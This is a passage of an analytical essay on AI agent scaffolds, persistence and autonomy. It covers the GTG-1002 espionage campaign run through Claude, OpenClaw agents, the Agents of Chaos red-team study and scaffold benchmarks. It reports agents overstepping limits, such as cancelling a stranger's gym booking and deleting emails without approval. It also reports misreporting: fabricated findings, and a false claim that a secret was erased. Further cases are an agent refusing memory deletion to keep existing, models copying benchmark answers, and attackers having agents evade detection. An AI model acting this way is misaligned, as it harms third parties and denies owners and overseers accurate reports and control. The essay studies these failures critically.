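Anthropic gives Claude's and the human operator's working times for two example tasks. Finding and exploiting a vulnerability took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator accounted for 4% of the working time in the first task and 5% in the second. Anthropic's estimate of the human share of total effort is higher, at 10 to 20%, presumably because it includes choosing targets and setting up.

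Some of the harm also came before a person's approval. Claude tested the weakness on the target's live systems before anyone approved the break-in. In the database example, it had already set up lasting access for the group and downloaded the data by the time a person decided what to take. The person approving each step could still stop the next one.

### Where the goal and the memory lay

The operators aimed to spy on these organisations. They gave Claude separate tasks and, according to Anthropic, did not tell it the malicious purpose behind them. ChaosGPT's prompt contained its whole goal, whereas someone reading a single prompt from this campaign might have found only a request to test a system. The arrangement resembles Carlsmith's automated chief executive, in which the parts together pursue something that no single part is trying to achieve, except that the parts here included people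 who knew the overall purpose.

Anthropic says the framework kept track of each attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined the results. It also says Claude "maintained persistent operational context" across sessions spanning several days, but this can't be literally true, since a model stores nothing between calls. Claude contributed to the memory by writing files that listed what it had found, what it had taken and how far each attack had got. The files let an attack resume after an interruption and let one operator take over from another.

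The framework also supplied most of the persistence by choosing each new request based on what Claude had found so far. The operators needed to return only for the decisions. The table compares this division of labour with that of HustleGPT, where a person acted on a model's plans.

| Function | HustleGPT | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fall wrote it into the prompt | The operators held it, and Claude received tasks |
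| Plans | GPT-4 proposed the business and each next step; Fall could refuse | People chose targets and phases; Claude planned the steps within a phase |
| Memory between sessions | The saved conversation and Fall's updates | The framework's records and files that Claude wrote |
| Persistence | Fall came back with another prompt | The framework sent the next request |
| Actions | Fall | Claude, through its tools |
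| Checks on results | Fall, who followed advice he thought was bad | The operators, who had to verify Claude's claims |
| End | Fall lost interest or stopped for personal reasons | Anthropic banned the accounts |

People set the goals for both HustleGPT and the GTG-1002 campaign. The main difference is that Fall did the manual work for HustleGPT, while GTG-1002's operators made decisions at only a few points. The number of operators therefore limited the campaign much less than Fall's working speed limited HustleGPT. The group could have carried on after losing any one operator, but it depended on a company that could close its accounts.

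### The dispute over the figures

Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, which at the peak reached several per second. (Its blog post first gave the peak as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) A person could not type or approve each request at that rate. The rate is weaker evidence of how much Claude decided in each request, because a script that sends the same question about a thousand servers would also produce a high rate. Two requests a second spread over ten attacks is also only one every five seconds for each attack.

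It is also unclear what the percentage measures. The report applies it to tactical work, and the blog post applies it to the campaign as a whole. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told two House subcommittees in December that the attack suggested a figure of 80 to 90% or more of the human tasks an effective attack requires, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The model's share can differ a great deal between these measures, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. Suppose its records showed 85 units of work by the model and 15 by people, and people had done another 50 units elsewhere, building the framework or checking results. The model's share of all the work would be 85 out of 150, or 57%.

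Checking Claude's work may have taken the operators considerable time. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to validate everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent loop can catch a false password by trying it, but it may not detect that a supposed secret is public. Anthropic doesn't explain how the operators fit all this validation into reviews of a few minutes.

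Outside researchers had broader doubts. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work the model did, not how often it succeeded. The model's invented findings and the many failed attacks suggest that GTG-1002 had much the same trouble with it as Tentler did.

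Ars Technica also asked what good the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. That depends on how much time each attempt takes. If a skilled team needed 100 hours per target and succeeded one time in five, it would spend 500 hours per success. If a team with such a framework needed 15 hours per target and succeeded one time in ten, it would spend 150. The low success rate is a good reason to doubt that Claude was a better hacker than people, but it doesn't show that the group wasted its effort.

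The weakest part of Anthropic's case was the evidence it published. It named no victims and gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have breached their systems. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, thought the omission suggested that Anthropic didn't want others to contradict it. He expected no practical effect on defenders, who can already detect the publicly available tools that the group used. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. A columnist for SC Media pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from government agencies and victims, and with analysis by independent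 researchers.

Graham's testimony repeated the estimate without adding an independent source. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which announced the hearing, used the more careful label "partially autonomous". Anthropic seems to accept something close to that. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that both the company and outside experts said effective attacks of this kind still need skilled humans. The broad division of labour is plausible, since coding agents do long stretches of legitimate work in the same way, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

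### What the reports of 2026 add

GTG-1002 was unusual for its time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, and 69% used Claude to develop tools for them. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered.

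The three Anthropic researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 got 100, although it used only 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The researchers attribute the difference to its scaffold, which chained the techniques together. The scaffold is probably part of the explanation, but the score also depends on the attacker's threat profile and the impact of the attack. A state-sponsored group that had broken into government agencies would have scored high on both, whatever scaffold it used.

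By September 2026, similar scaffolds had spread to criminals and lone activists, some of whom had downloaded one, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). People still chose most targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Some operations ran for hours or days between these decisions with little supervision. In others, a person made every targeting decision. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that people directed at every step, so how much of the work people did is a poor measure of harm. These were the most notable cases Anthropic had found, so they can't show how much people do in a typical attack.

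This report addressed one of the complaints about the earlier one by including indicators of compromise. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, written for the news site The Record, Martin (2026) reported that security experts largely applauded it, but noted that it still gave no overall figures for misuse.

### Which functions could pass to the software next

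A person approved the break-ins in GTG-1002's campaign, but attackers have already begun to leave that decision to AI systems. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts reported a system that wrote and launched attacks on web applications "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system's settings included a note describing it as a pilot.

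For one target, removing the approval saves only minutes in an attack that lasts hours, so Gwern's argument from speed is a weak reason for attackers to do it. The saving matters more with many targets. At ten minutes per decision, making five decisions for each of a thousand targets would take a person more than 800 hours. Making the decisions also gives an operator the chance to notice that an attack has gone further than intended or hit the wrong organisation. If software makes them, mistakes spread as fast as the loop runs.

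The operators would find it harder to hand over the checking to the model. After two software fixes came out in October 2026, hundreds of attack programs that didn't work appeared online, many apparently written by language models, and defenders had to test each one. An attacker who relied on such output without checking it would waste a lot of effort. But once models can reliably check their own findings, the operators will lose one of their main remaining tasks.

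The choice of targets has also started to shift from people to software. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose survey software added to its own list of targets after each round, based on what it had just found. People had set the original scope and could presumably have narrowed it. If they stopped reading the list, they would be giving only a general instruction, such as to gather information about a certain industry, and the model's interpretation of that instruction would determine who got attacked. Context compaction could also drop a limit on the scope.

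*BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, compares GTG-1002's four to six human decision points with a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents carried out that break-in from start to finish while their developers were evaluating them, and no human attacker chose the target. The Hugging Face case comes closer to misalignment because nobody had asked the agents to do it, whereas GTG-1002's operators got roughly what they wanted from Claude. Whether harm done for human aims supports the agency premise is a separate question.

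Some of the 2026 operations also worked around attempts to stop them. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rework the malware until it went undetected. The people in the group mostly stepped in to revise the agents' instructions, as Sumner did with his port. Other attackers stole access to AI models from their victims and used it to run their next attacks, so banning the attackers' own accounts would no longer have been enough to stop them. People designed these arrangements to evade detection and get free computing power, both of which are on or close to Carlsmith's list of instrumental goals. A system that took such steps without instructions would be much better evidence for his argument.

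## OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs without being asked

In the cases so far, a person had to start each piece of work, but OpenClaw can start work by itself. The software developer Peter Steinberger released this free, open-source scaffold in November 2025. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and connect it to a model of their choice. The owner talks to it through WhatsApp, Discord or another messaging app. It can read and write files, run programs and, if the owner allows it, use their email and calendar. It keeps running after a conversation ends, and by default it calls the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing.

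OpenClaw became popular at the start of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, early owners mostly used it to run Claude Code from their phones, and later ones had it book flights, control devices in their homes and manage social media accounts. An early sign of its spread was Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reported in February 2026 that 2.6 million agents had registered there in its first weeks. One person can register many agents, so the number of owners may have been much smaller.

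### The files

OpenClaw keeps what it needs to remember in a folder of plain text files. On first launch, it prompts the owner to name the agent, describe its personality, and describe themselves, then saves the answers in these files. The table follows OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* documentation as of November 2026, except for the last row, which describes the design in mid-2026.

| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
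|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, such as rules and priorities | Start of every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | Private sessions with the owner, not group chats |
| Daily logs | Detailed notes, one file per day | Today's and yesterday's at the start of a session, older ones through a search |
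| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for the scheduled wake-up | Each wake-up |

AutoGPT also saved notes, but it erased most of them whenever it restarted. OpenClaw's files last until a person or the agent changes them. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, sums up the arrangement as "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen."

An agent that can edit AGENTS.md can rewrite its own operating instructions. It can adapt by writing down how it fixed a problem and using the note next time. But the owner is no longer the only one who writes the agent's goals, and a mistake in MEMORY.md comes back in every later session unless the owner opens the file and corrects it.

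### The wake-up

The software calls its scheduled check a heartbeat. OpenClaw's mid-2026 documentation describes it in enough detail to follow one from start to finish:

1. A timer goes off every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login.
2. The software looks at HEARTBEAT.md. If the file contains nothing but blank lines and headings, it skips the call to save money.
3. Otherwise, it sends the model the usual context and a prompt to read the checklist and follow it strictly.
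4. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code, HEARTBEAT_OK, and the software discards the reply.
5. If something does, the model requests tools in an ordinary agent loop or writes an alert.
6. Anything the agent writes to its files is available at the next wake-up.

In the picnic example, suppose a person writes at noon on Monday, "Keep an eye on Saturday's forecast, and email my sister if it turns to rain." The agent adds a line for this task to HEARTBEAT.md. By noon on Saturday the timer has gone off 240 times, and each time the model receives that line and checks the forecast. The model doesn't need to remember earlier calls, because the timer triggers each call and the file stores the goal. The model only has to judge the current forecast.

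The owner can easily remove both parts by setting the interval to zero and clearing the checklist, or can limit wake-ups to certain hours. Clearing the checklist is safer than deleting it, because if the file is missing the call goes ahead anyway and the model decides what to do. The default prompt also includes "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", which keeps the agent from resuming an errand its owner has forgotten. By default, the software does not forward the results of a wake-up to the owner's messaging app, so an owner who has not changed this setting may have to check what the agent did.

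Running all day costs money. A wake-up that includes the whole conversation history takes about 100,000 tokens, so 48 wake-ups use 4.8 million tokens a day, and the agent usually finds that nothing has happened. The documentation suggests starting each wake-up in a fresh session, which cuts the use per wake-up to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. The agent then has to rely entirely on its files to know what happened earlier.

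### What a summary leaves out

An agent that runs for weeks has its history summarised many times, a process called compaction. As a safeguard, OpenClaw prompts the model shortly before compaction to save anything important to its memory files. This helps only if the model picks out the right things. Instructions in AGENTS.md are safe because the software reloads the file, but an instruction the owner typed in a chat survives only if it gets into the summary or the notes.

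Compacting an agent's history into a summary is more likely to preserve a task than a restriction on it. Each email the agent sorts adds another line about sorting to the history, so any reasonable summary will mention the sorting. A condition such as "wait for my approval" may appear only once, near the beginning, and the risk of losing it grows with each compaction. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a given sentence, the chance that the sentence survives seven compactions is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

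Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, ran into this problem in February 2026. By her account, she had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real one, it began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to end it. Yue attributed the failure to compaction. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the instruction to wait was lost.

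Her explanation fits the start of the incident better than the rest. Compaction can remove an old instruction, but she sent her orders to stop after the deletions had begun. A new message reaches the model only when the scaffold includes it in a call, and a scaffold may hold messages until the current run ends. If that happened here, the model didn't resist being stopped, because it never received the orders. If the messages did reach the model and it kept deleting, the fault is more worrying, and compaction doesn't explain it.

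In either case, the agent kept pursuing its goal quite efficiently but had lost a condition on it. An owner can protect such a condition by putting it in AGENTS.md, but the model could still fail to follow it. A scaffold that requires a click from the owner before running any delete command gives firmer protection, since no summary can remove that check.

### The gym waiting list

Six months later, an OpenClaw agent did harm even though it hadn't forgotten anything. Andrew, who works for an Australian company that sells AI to businesses, found booking gym classes a chore, so he had his agent, which ran on Claude, do it. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covered the story on 10 August, after the broadcaster ABC Australia had reported it.

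The agent first discovered that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, then asked whether there was a way to move him up. In the reply quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent said the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and "it actually went through", which moved Andrew up to third. When he asked the agent to put the person back, it apologised and said it couldn't. He then had it write an email to the software provider about the flaw.

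Andrew had asked a question and, in Karnofsky's terms, wanted a tool's answer, a description of what was possible. The agent instead carried out the action to find out. It described the cancellation as a test of the system's security checks. That may be a fair account, because it removed only one of the three people ahead of Andrew, and removing all three would have put him at the top. But it could have run a harmless test by trying to cancel Andrew's own place from another account, or simply reported that the system seemed to lack a check. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the agent had lost track of the goal. It moved Andrew one place closer to the class but gave too little weight to the person whose place it cancelled.

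The security company Aikido Security tried to repeat the incident. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), a short summary of press coverage, Aikido built an imitation booking site with the same two weaknesses and ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it in OpenClaw ten times. The agent got around the booking limit in nine runs. In two it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking, and one of those transcripts included an expression of regret. With only ten runs, two cancellations are compatible with a true cancellation rate of about 3% to 56%. Aikido had also turned off extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and this may have made the agent more careless. Even so, the result makes it less likely that Andrew's case was a fluke.

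Bonk also mentions an OpenClaw agent that published a hit piece about a programmer who had rejected its code. If the agent was still trying to get its code accepted, the article put pressure on the programmer, which would count as planning around an obstacle. If its SOUL.md described a combative character, the model may instead have been writing what its persona called for, much like ChaosGPT's tweets. Determining which explanation is right would require the agent's files and its logs from the hours before publication.

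### Six agents and twenty researchers

News stories are a biased sample, because agents that book the right class rarely make the news. *Agents of Chaos* is biased in a similar direction, since its participants were trying to cause failures, but the researchers recorded everything. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner and its own virtual machine, and gave them email accounts, access to Discord and permission to run any command. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to confuse, trick or break the agents, usually ones they didn't own.

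The agents started far less on their own than OpenClaw's design suggests, and most of the persistence in these systems still came from people. An agent could put a plan in its checklist and work through it at each wake-up, but Shapira and colleagues found that theirs almost never did. The agents asked people for detailed instructions instead, even when an owner had told one to act autonomously. The scheduled wake-ups often failed to fire until an upgrade on 10 February, but the pattern did not change afterwards.

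According to Bau Lab's introduction, some of the same agents set up email without anyone telling them how and repaired it at 3 a.m. without being asked, but Shapira and colleagues write that setting up email took "significant human assistance". The introduction seems to be partly the agents' own work, since it lists "a website about itself" among the things they built. If so, it is another example of the study's finding that the agents' reports often did not match what they had done.

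The clearest case began when a researcher emailed an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash mentioned to others that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that. After she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the email account, checked twice that she approved, and did it. It then reported that the secret was gone, but it had only wiped its own email program. The owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's server, and he had to reinstall the program by hand. The next day Ash published a post about the episode with the phrase "Nuclear options work".

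Ash took up someone else's goal, damaged its owner's property for it and didn't achieve it. Milder versions of this happened throughout the study. The agents did most of what strangers asked unless the request looked obviously harmful. One researcher invented a deadline and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine. An agent named Jarvis refused to give out a social security number when asked directly, but it forwarded the complete email that contained the number, along with bank details. The owner's authority was only text in the agent's context, and a stranger's urgent message could outweigh it.

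The study also tested whether the agents would stop when appropriate. In one trial, a researcher asked Ash to put a timestamp in a file and watch the file for changes. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported "Setup Complete!" In another, Ash and an agent called Flux were told to answer each other's messages with a comment and a new question. They continued for at least nine days and designed a system for coordinating agents without anyone asking for it. In the notation used earlier for a scaffold, nobody had written a *T* that would end the run, and the model created new work whenever it received a new message.

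The conversation wasted little, using about 60,000 tokens over those nine days. That is less than a single wake-up with full history would use, if both figures were counted the same way. People can also misjudge such loops. In an earlier episode, an owner saw two agents apparently answering each other endlessly, panicked and permanently shut one down, then later learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

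The most interesting episode for the risk argument concerned Ash's memory. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them, pretending to be inconsolable, rejected every remedy Ash offered. Ash removed names from its files, showed him what it had removed and agreed to leave the server. It claimed that the record was gone, although the names were still in the conversation history that the software sent with each call to the model. But it refused to delete its whole memory file, replying that if forgiveness meant ceasing to exist "as a coherent agent", it had to decline. It still refused when another agent argued against its decision.

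This is thin evidence for even an early form of self-preservation, which is on Carlsmith's list of instrumental goals. The person asking had no authority over the file, so a well-behaved agent should have refused, and the language about existence may come from a persona file that encourages the model to write as a character with an identity. Ash also didn't resist its owner. It had spent an hour committing to leave the server, but it stopped after one message from him saying that the server was his and it should stay. Having the owner ask for the deletion himself would be a better test.

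Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples, since one is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They make no claim about how often such failures happen. They place their agents at level two on a scale of autonomy from zero to five, which means the agents can carry out well-defined parts of a task but can't reliably recognise when to hand it back to a person.

### How often everyday errands go wrong

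Rates come from a much larger test, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026). It gave twelve models 100 everyday tasks modelled on more than 10 million real requests, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or reconciling payments. Most tasks came with a folder of well over a hundred files, some of them out of date and some containing phishing emails. Each combination of model, scaffold and effort level tried each task three times, for 53,100 runs in all. Every run began with a request, so the test doesn't cover scheduled wake-ups. Koc, who announced the test on 24 November in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026), works for the OpenClaw Foundation, the nonprofit that led the study. OpenClaw had the best average score of the five scaffolds tested, but the margin was far too small to mean anything.

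The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three tries, and 48.8% all three times. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success on each attempt, these last two figures would be about 95% and 24%, so the agent's reliability must have varied by task. It passed about half the tasks every time, failed a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. An owner who sees one of these mixed tasks work once and schedules it to run daily will probably see it fail on some days.

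A run had to satisfy every item on a checklist to pass, so not every failure was serious. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right place, but only 152 passed, mostly because the answers did not name the files that supported the choice. Another model did most of the grading, and in a separate check it gave both a pass and a fail to six of 40 unchanged answers, so some of the apparent unreliability came from the grading.

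The checklists also had safety items, such as not revealing private information in a reply, and 8,340 of all the runs (15.7%) failed at least one. These failures give a rough indication of whether harm comes from pursuing a goal too well or from losing track of it, the question raised by the inbox and gym cases. In 2,589 of them (31%), the agent did everything else correctly, as Andrew's agent did when it moved him up the list. In the other 69%, it also got the task itself wrong.

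The real number of harmful runs is probably lower. Human annotators reviewed 17 safety failures flagged by the automatic marker and agreed with only ten. Many of the items also penalised omissions. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the safety item that agents failed most often required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. Agents failed it in 422 of 531 attempts, and an answer that never mentioned the pickup counted as a failure.

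## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

Tests such as ShellBench compare scaffolds as well as models. Researchers can measure how much the scaffold matters by running one model in several scaffolds on tasks that a program can grade, then comparing the scores. Wang and colleagues did this with medical tasks and also kept the server, context window and time limit the same. They counted everything else, including prompts, tool formats and stopping rules, as part of the scaffold.

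Chance affects the comparison because a model's output is randomly sampled. An agent that attempts the same tasks twice usually gets two different scores. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, in which scores differed by up to 6 percentage points. A 5-point gap between two scaffolds is therefore weak evidence that one is better unless the researchers ran each more than once.

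### Large gaps

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, reading a file and doing a calculation. The first scaffold, ReAct, is the simple agent loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second calls the same model in three roles, to plan the work, carry it out and review progress. The third prompts the model to write a complete plan without any tools, then starts a fresh conversation to carry it out. Each model had three attempts at each of 139 questions.

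On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 84% right in the three-role scaffold and 56% in ReAct, a gap of 28 points. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus depended on its scaffold at least as much as Haiku did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions.

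Some of the 28-point gap may come from the tools and not from the way the loop works, because ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. The figure also leaves out many runs that were broken by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Starace reasonably prefers to leave them out, since the fault had nothing to do with the scaffold's quality. But the fault arose when a model fetched a web page, and it mostly affected two of the three scaffolds, so leaving these runs out may also have removed some of the harder questions from those two scaffolds' results.

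*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger gaps, taken from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. On a small set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for repairing software, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. With the same switch, GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

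Zhang and colleagues conclude that a ranking of models means little unless each entrant discloses its scaffold. They also argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In their experiment, three such models attempted 100 software repairs in three scaffolds. The most basic scaffold could not compress the history, retry after an error or check the result, while the most complete one could do all three. Switching from the most basic scaffold to the most complete raised the average score from 53% to 63%, whereas the three models' averages were within 2 points of each other. The ranking also depended on the scaffold, with each model coming first in one of the three.

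### Small gaps

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three free coding scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, which could be chance with so few tasks. Token use varied much more. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the OpenCode scaffold used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as the 28,000 Goose used.

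That factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose averaged 18 turns per task, so its total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn. A stateless model has to receive the instructions and the history again at every turn, which would normally take thousands of tokens. Vats and Golev used the counts each scaffold reported, and they name differences in accounting as one likely cause of the gap. Goose may not count the text it resends.

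Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of a benchmark of long programming tasks, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Only the weakest model, Inkling, varied much, from 84.1% to 91.6%. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run passed or failed, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Almost all of the remaining 65% was variation from run to run on particular tasks.

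Liu and Han's comparison is the most careful because they also reran their agents with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent, which its developers describe as a 100-line agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and never summarises the history. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

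Particular pairings of model and scaffold still mattered. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had hit the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about it.

### Why the results disagree

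Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers compared. Wang and colleagues write the average score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on run *σ* as

*y* = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ + *ε*

where *μ* is the overall average, *α* is the model's effect, *β* is the scaffold's effect, *γ* is the extra effect of a particular pairing, and *ε* is the variation between repeated runs. The scaffold's share is the part of the total variance that comes from *β* and *γ*.

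The scaffold's share of the variance depends on how much the models differ, even when the scaffold's effect stays the same. Suppose every model scores 10 points higher in scaffold B than in scaffold A. If one model scores 50 and 60 and another scores 52 and 62, the variance of the four scores is 26, of which the scaffold contributes 25, or 96%. If one model instead scores 30 and 40 and the other 70 and 80, the variance is 425, and the scaffold still contributes 25, or only 6%.

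The studies follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues reported their own share, and the others follow from the average scores in each paper.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Share of variance from the scaffold and its pairing with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three, chosen for similar scores | One basic, two with added features | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | Five, with 26 to 120 billion parameters | Five finished products | About 25% |
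| Dan and colleagues | Three, two of them near a perfect score | Three finished products | 20% |
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | Seven, from fairly weak to among the strongest | Three finished products | About 5% |

Dan and colleagues' 0.3% is much smaller than their 20% in the table because it is a share of the variance in single runs, and most of that variance comes from task difficulty and luck. Averaging over 642 tasks removes most of the variance from these sources. Two of their models also scored about 96% or more in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement.

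The size of the gap also depends on which scaffolds are compared. The gaps of 34 to 48 points are between a scaffold for software repair and a general one, whereas Liu and Han compared scaffolds that all serve programmers. A scaffold can also score badly because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark's software and 73.4% with a complete one. Some of the large gaps may therefore mainly show how much a poorly fitted scaffold can lower a good model's score.

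Internet access can also distort scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked every connection except the one to the model. With internet access, a scaffold with better web tools could have scored higher just by making the answers easier to find.

The gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds also overstates the real difference between them, because random variation between runs produces a gap even when all of them are equally good. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between the best and worst of five identical scaffolds, each run once, will average about 3.5 points.

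The studies agree more about the scaffold's effect on cost, although the size of that effect depends on the model. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one of three scaffolds and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models and three to four times as much for another. For an agent that runs all day, such as OpenClaw, cost limits persistence, since a scaffold that costs a third as much can wake the model three times as often on the same budget.

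### When added parts get in the way

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested whether an agent with more components does better, as developers often assume. The experiment used five common components: instructions to plan, access to tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations of these components turned on or off.

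Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did best with tools alone on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one article. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. Averaged over ten repeats, the model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did best with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, getting 43% correct. With all five components it got 24%, only slightly more than the 22% it got with tools alone.

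Liu then calculated each component's Shapley value, the average change in score from adding that component across all possible orders of adding the five. On HotpotQA, tools raised the model's score by an average of 0.177, while the planning instruction lowered it by 0.029. Prompt length alone didn't explain the interference, since padding the prompt to the same length did much less damage. AutoGPT's prompt had required a plan and a criticism in every reply, which may also have hurt its performance, though GPT-4 was a stronger model than Liu's.

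Interference between components weakened as models improved. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 0.369 with tools alone, 0.441 with tools and reflection, and 0.372 with every component. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 whichever components Liu added. The trend is tentative because the models differ in more than size and only the smallest had repeated runs. The components were mostly short prompts, and the model had at most four steps per question. Compaction or long-term memory might help more on a task that lasts for hours.

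Others have reported results similar to Liu's. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%. Wang and colleagues hid tools behind a search function to save context, but found that this could increase token use or reduce accuracy.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A scaffold can still greatly change the result of a very strong model, as two scores from September 2026 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

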